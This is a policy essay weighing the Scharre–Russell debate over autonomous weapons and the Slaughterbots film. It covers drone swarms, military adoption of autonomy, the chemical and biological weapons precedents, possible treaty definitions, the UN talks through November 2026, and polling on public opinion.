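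Coordinating a large number of drones is harder for human pilots than for software. Ten thousand piloted drones need ten thousand pilots, as Scharre pointed out to 80,000 Hours, and no terrorist group could recruit and train that many in secret. He said autonomy "totally breaks up the dynamic", because one person could launch a swarm of 100 drones, and militaries could then control a practically unlimited number. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark make nearly the same claim, that autonomy lets a few people launch almost unlimited numbers. Scharre still saw physical limits in manufacturing, transport and maintenance. Those are limits on supply, so once the software works, his fourth objection depends heavily on his third.

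In February 2018, Scharre predicted larger and more autonomous attacks that would stay below the scale of a WMD. Attacks since then best fit the prediction about scale. In August 2018, someone tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones. Breaking Defense mentions this attack alongside the Islamic State's use of small drones as flying bombs. In January 2024, the Houthis launched 18 attack drones and three missiles toward ships in the Red Sea, and American and British forces shot down all of them, according to US Central Command. The Houthis used slightly more drones than were used in the Syria attack six years earlier, and they had the backing of a state.

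There is much less evidence for the growth in autonomy that Scharre expected, and no clear case of a terrorist swarm. Choussat had good reason to mention one, but he describes a mass drone attack on a city only as a hypothetical. The lack of a clear case supports Scharre so far. It doesn't show that he will stay right, because Russell also thought that small groups would do better with human pilots for now, and neither expected piloted drones to kill on the scale of a WMD.

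### How soon armies will use more autonomy

In his February reply, which CNAS reproduces in part, Scharre attributed much of the dispute to how institutions react to technology. The technology has advanced a great deal in the eight years since, so readers can now see how far institutions have responded.

According to Choussat, human pilots in Ukraine still steered most small drones by radio or cable in the second half of 2026, and software usually took over only for the last part of the attack. By then a person had already chosen the target, so these drones mostly aren't autonomous weapons. Choussat describes the Russian V2U, one of the more advanced models, as semiautonomous. The drones also don't cooperate much. Scharre said in 2025 that 10,000 drones that each found their own target would be very different from 10,000 that worked together.

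Choussat argues that this tells us little about the danger to civilians. Armies keep human pilots because a drone on a confusing battlefield has to tell a camouflaged enemy from a camouflaged friend, avoid decoys and find the weak point of an armored vehicle, and software isn't yet good enough at this. Someone who wanted to massacre civilians could skip nearly all of it. Drones can already navigate buildings and track people, so he thinks the only work left is to combine these abilities in a small, cheap machine, and that the technology for an indiscriminate weapon is ready or very nearly ready.

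The argument is a good reply to anyone reassured by the fact that drones in Ukraine have human pilots. It is less conclusive about cost and numbers. The drones he cites for searching buildings typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and his much lower price for a disposable version is an estimate. Combining known abilities in one reliable product can also take years, as it has with self-driving cars.

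Choussat says that ethics and the military's other priorities hold these weapons back more than engineering does. Scharre nearly agrees, but they differ on how long the restraint will last. Choussat thinks ordinary engineering and mass production will eventually make cheap swarms of thousands or even millions of killer drones available to everyone, and that it matters little whether this takes 5, 10 or 15 years. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next 5 to 10 years, and small swarms in perhaps 15 to 20.

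Scharre's main reason for expecting a longer timeline was that armies change slowly. He said US Air Force crews who fly drones from the ground still wear flight suits because being a pilot matters so much to the service. He also cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI took up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, which he thought showed that it wasn't really a priority. Less than a year later, Hegseth announced the new command. It may turn out to be another slow bureaucracy, but it is aimed at the obstacle that Scharre's timeline depends on. Scharre also admitted that AI keeps surprising him, and that things he had expected around 2040 were already happening.

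A slow Pentagon is only partly reassuring, because Air Force culture doesn't constrain terrorists. Scharre worries about new technology that would let small groups kill on an enormous scale, but he said that autonomous weapons and swarms were "not really the scary stuff" and that AI-designed biological weapons frightened him more.

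## Whether a ban would work

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark want a ban on autonomous weapons too. They call Scharre's view that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive "inconsistent with the historical record" and dismiss trust in an unregulated arms race as wishful thinking.

In December 2017, Scharre had objected that a ban "won't stop terrorists from fashioning crude DIY robotic weapons" and might not even cover the drones in the film, because they are "fairly discriminate". The laws of war already forbid weapons that can't tell soldiers from civilians, and early campaigners worried a great deal about machines hitting the wrong people. Human Rights Watch, for example, described a robot that attacks children because they are playing with toy guns. The film's drone kills exactly the people on its list, so a treaty against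 indiscriminate weapons would not cover it. Russell later also criticized the focus on accidental targeting, calling it "a strategic mistake" in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, because it drew attention away from what the weapons could do when they worked.

The remark about wishful thinking is hard to dispute, but Scharre's objections don't commit him to an unregulated race, since governments can limit a weapon without banning it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the naval powers signed largely to avoid a costly race to build warships. The two sides mainly disagree about what happened when governments tried bans.

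### The chemical and biological precedents

Russell told Crowder he thought a ban would work like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons are "extremely low-tech" and anyone can look up how to make them, he said, but nobody mass-produces them because of the convention. "The whole point is you keep large quantities off the market." The chemical industry has to help. A company that gets an order for 500 tons of an ingredient for a chemical weapon must find out who the customer is before shipping it. Russell wanted drone makers to check their customers in the same way and to report orders above a certain size. He also liked the idea of drones that won't fly outside the country where they were sold, though he granted that people can defeat any computer security measure.

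Russell has a good answer to Scharre's point about terrorists. He needs a treaty to stop factories from mass-producing these weapons, but not to stop someone from building a few crude ones in a garage, because he thinks the danger of mass destruction begins with tens of thousands. Under such a treaty, the company in the film could hardly present its product on stage, let alone fill a $25 million order.

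The best evidence that such bans can work comes from Scharre himself. He and Lamberth count the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violators. They also reject the explanation that armies gave up gas because it was useless, because even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks and protective suits, which slow them down and worsen their aim. If military usefulness were all that mattered, they write, far more states would use gas.

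But Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than law or disapproval does. Germany used poison gas extensively during the Second World War, but never against a country that could retaliate with gas. Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, gassed his own people, who couldn't retaliate. Russell cites Syria as a success, because other countries came down "extremely hard" on it. Either way, the threat of retaliation would do little to deter the attackers in the film, since nobody knows who they are.

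Russell also uses the biological ban to appeal to American self-interest. In 1966 a group of American scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Johnson gave no public answer. His successor, Richard Nixon, concluded that the weapons would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. Britain helped start the talks that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. The parallel is strong because a country with the world's most expensive armed forces has little to gain from a cheap weapon that lets weaker enemies kill on the same scale.

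The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model, however. Russell told Crowder that its big weakness was that it had no verification and didn't require industry to cooperate. The same laboratory equipment can serve a vaccine program or a weapons program, so outsiders can't learn much without going inside and checking the records, which the convention gave nobody the right to do routinely. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons program for most of the next two decades, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

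The Soviet biological weapons program is probably the best historical support for Scharre's description of a ban as "counterproductive", since the United States gave up the weapons while the Soviet Union secretly made more. The program didn't persuade the United States to resume production, but it shows that Russell's plan depends on copying the chemical treaty's inspections and industry checks, which are hard to replicate for drones.

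### Why drones are harder to ban

Arms control is "the exception rather than the rule", in Scharre and Lamberth's words, and they describe several failures. Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but within decades they were in widespread use. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to restrict the use of submarines and bombers, but the limits failed in wartime, when commanders found them impractical. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held up much better. It defines clearly what is forbidden, and militaries give up little because they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

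Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether a weapons ban succeeds depends on whether governments want it and whether they can make it work. Governments weigh how horrible a weapon seems against how useful it is, and usefulness usually counts for more. A workable ban also needs a clear rule about what is prohibited and a way to see whether others are complying. It helps if only a few countries have to agree. Complete bans have mostly done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

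By these standards, autonomous weapons are a difficult case. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues would prefer that nobody had developed "killer robots", but argue that it is too late for a ban. They say that banned weapons tend to be inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons aren't inherently inhumane or ineffective. The Economist had similar doubts in December 2017. It recalled a remark made after the first nuclear explosion, that the only secret worth keeping, that "the damn things work", was out. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades later, which weakens the comparison, but small drones don't require the rare materials and huge factories that nuclear weapons do.

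Drones' civilian uses are a smaller obstacle to a ban than they appear. The Biological Weapons Convention solved a similar problem without banning disease agents outright. As The Trench's *No humanitarian justification for biological weapons* explains, a country may keep such agents only for protective or other peaceful purposes, in types and amounts that fit those purposes. A drone treaty could likewise let farmers and photographers keep their drones.

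The larger obstacle to a ban is that small armed drones have ordinary military uses. Armies have many lawful reasons to buy 100,000 of them, and Ukraine uses up that many in a couple of weeks. A large stock of anthrax, by contrast, is strong evidence of cheating, because no army can lawfully attack anyone with it. An order large enough to alarm a chemical company would be routine for a drone maker, and even if the maker had to report it, inspectors would learn little about whether the drones were autonomous.

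Looking at a drone would not show whether it complied with a ban. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" weapon can look the same as a "dumb" one of the same type, because the difference is in the software. Governments could let inspectors examine the code, but that might reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and an army could install new software as soon as the inspectors left.

One solution Scharre and Lamberth proposed in October 2022 is to prohibit all small armed drones, including piloted ones. This ban would be the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on a drone's software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because it would have been harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Ukraine's drone industry was still small when the proposal was published, but neither Ukraine nor Russia would now agree to fight without these drones, so the ban has become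 one of the hardest to get.

Delay has also weakened the case for other bans. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments can give up a new weapon more easily before their armies depend on it. When Russell and Scharre argued in 2017, armies mostly did not yet depend on autonomous weapons, but that is much less true now.

The January article is right that some weapons bans have worked, and the chemical treaty is a serious precedent. But a ban on this particular weapon could still probably be weak, and the historical record doesn't rule that out. The obstacles are greatest in getting armies to obey a ban among themselves. Even if several armies cheated, a treaty could still keep finished, reliable killing machines off the open market.

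### Which bans would cover the film's drones

Scharre's second objection depends on how a treaty defines the weapon. A definition based on indiscriminate harm would probably exclude the film's drones, but one based on whether a human decides on each attack would include them.

| Rule | Would it cover the film's drones? | What armies could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Yes | Remotely piloted drones, and antimissile defenses if the treaty exempts them |
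| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Yes | Autonomous submarines, aircraft and weapons against vehicles |
| Ban on small autonomous weapons that target people | Yes, if the size limit is high enough | The above, plus larger autonomous weapons that target people |
| Rule requiring human control | Only if someone must control each attack | Any weapon with enough human control |

A total ban rests on the clearest moral principle, that machines should never decide to kill. It could still allow exceptions. According to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban only offensive weapons and exempt systems that fire automatically at incoming warheads. But a total ban would require the major powers to give up the autonomous submarines and aircraft they want most, which have little to do with the massacre in the film.

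A ban on weapons that target people probably best fits the argument about mass destruction. Aguirre wrote in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that FLI and other organizations had called for such a ban, with separate rules for some weapons that fight other machines. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that a treaty might take this form. The two kinds of weapon are hard to separate, though, because a drone that attacks trucks also kills drivers, and new software might turn it into a drone that attacks pedestrians.

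In late 2019, Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. The group considered allowing autonomous weapons only above a minimum weight and explosive payload. Russell compared this with the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that blew up inside the body. He thought a size limit could rule out swarms of microdrones and would be "better than nothing", but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit and a black market to appear. The war in Ukraine has also shown that drones much bigger than the film's now cost only a few hundred dollars, so a limit just above the size of a hand would still allow weapons that are nearly as cheap.

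Whether a rule requiring human control would stop the film's attack depends largely on its wording. Under the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", a commander could argue that drawing up the target list was judgment enough. Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control". In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write that this requires a person to understand what the system is doing, watch it in real time, be able to step in, and answer for the result. Nobody could do that for 100,000 microdrones at once, so this version would ban them. The Pentagon's wording would be easier for governments to sign because it leaves more room for interpretation, but that is also why it might fail to stop the attack.

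### The negotiations since 2017

In December 2017, Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50". He thought something weaker was possible, such as an informal moratorium or a promise by governments to notify one another of new weapons. Any member of the CCW can block a decision, so he called the agreement to continue after its first formal talks "a small victory". France and Germany had proposed a nonbinding declaration in favor of human control, but he thought it had gained little momentum. He named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct the talks.

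Scientific American reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others kept diplomats from even drafting a ban. In December 2021, a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons again ended without agreement on one. By then, as Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) noted, a UN report on Libya had raised the possibility that autonomous weapons had already killed people. The American government wanted a nonbinding code of conduct instead of a ban, and Russell counted only 30 countries that had declared support for a treaty.

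Russell predicted in Issues in Science and Technology that the effort would move to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block the others. Governments had taken that route in 1996 with the nuclear test ban treaty. He was partly right. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York. But the resolutions aren't binding, and the talks in Geneva continued.

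Diplomats met in Geneva again from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss the possible basis of a future agreement, as Travers (2026) described it in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write the text (The Science Diplomat, "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", November 2026). The governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

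News reports differed on whether to call this progress. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the 128 member states couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that talks would continue until 2028. Both accounts can be true, because diplomats can draft rules without promising to turn them into a treaty. Russell's ten years end in December 2027, so his pessimistic estimate will almost certainly prove right.

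Making a ban legally binding may matter less than the campaigners think. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had "little to no bearing on its success". Armies broke binding treaties in both world wars, while an informal arrangement from 1985 that limits exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons has lasted. Which countries take part matters more. Campaigners could go outside the UN, as they did with antipersonnel landmines, and seek a treaty among willing governments. But if the main makers of autonomous weapons stayed out, the treaty would do little to keep large quantities of these weapons off the market.

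### What the film and its defense changed

No known study isolates the effect of *Slaughterbots* on public opinion or on any government's position. The closest experiment looked at other science fiction. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, asked 1,000 Americans which of several hit films and television series they had seen, including some about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they were reminded of science fiction first, and half answered afterward. Neither the reminder nor the label "killer robots" had a significant effect on opinion overall, they reported in Good Authority. Keen viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

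This result is evidence against the idea that the public opposes these weapons only because campaigners have frightened people. It is weaker evidence about *Slaughterbots*, because remembering having seen a *Terminator* film is quite different from watching an eight-minute argument against a weapon. Carpenter also studied the campaign from the inside for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, through interviews and visits to its events, but she did so before *Slaughterbots* came out.

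Polls show wide opposition to autonomous weapons. Russell cites one in which 61% of adults across 28 countries favored a ban. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. A system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular in every country. The question described a defensive battlefield weapon, so people would presumably like a machine that hunts civilians even less.

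It is unclear how firm this opposition is. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) reports on tests of different descriptions of the weapons, in which support rose when they seemed more necessary. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military uses, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. This is only a correlation, and the questions about risk covered topics such as unemployment and voter manipulation. Still, a viewer frightened by *Slaughterbots* might support either a treaty or an effort by the army to get the drones first.

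Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* is more hopeful, pointing out that fear of nuclear war helped build public support for arms control. Russell reports that stills from the film gradually began to replace Terminators in news stories about autonomous weapons, which was one of his aims. But in 2022 he wrote that policy advocacy, public outreach and small expert meetings had all "yielded little progress so far". Later General Assembly votes show much wider support for international talks, but by then the war in Ukraine had made armed drones widely familiar, and the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general had called for a treaty.

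The January article has had even less visible effect than the film. Scharre answered it courteously, but there is no sign that it influenced any government.
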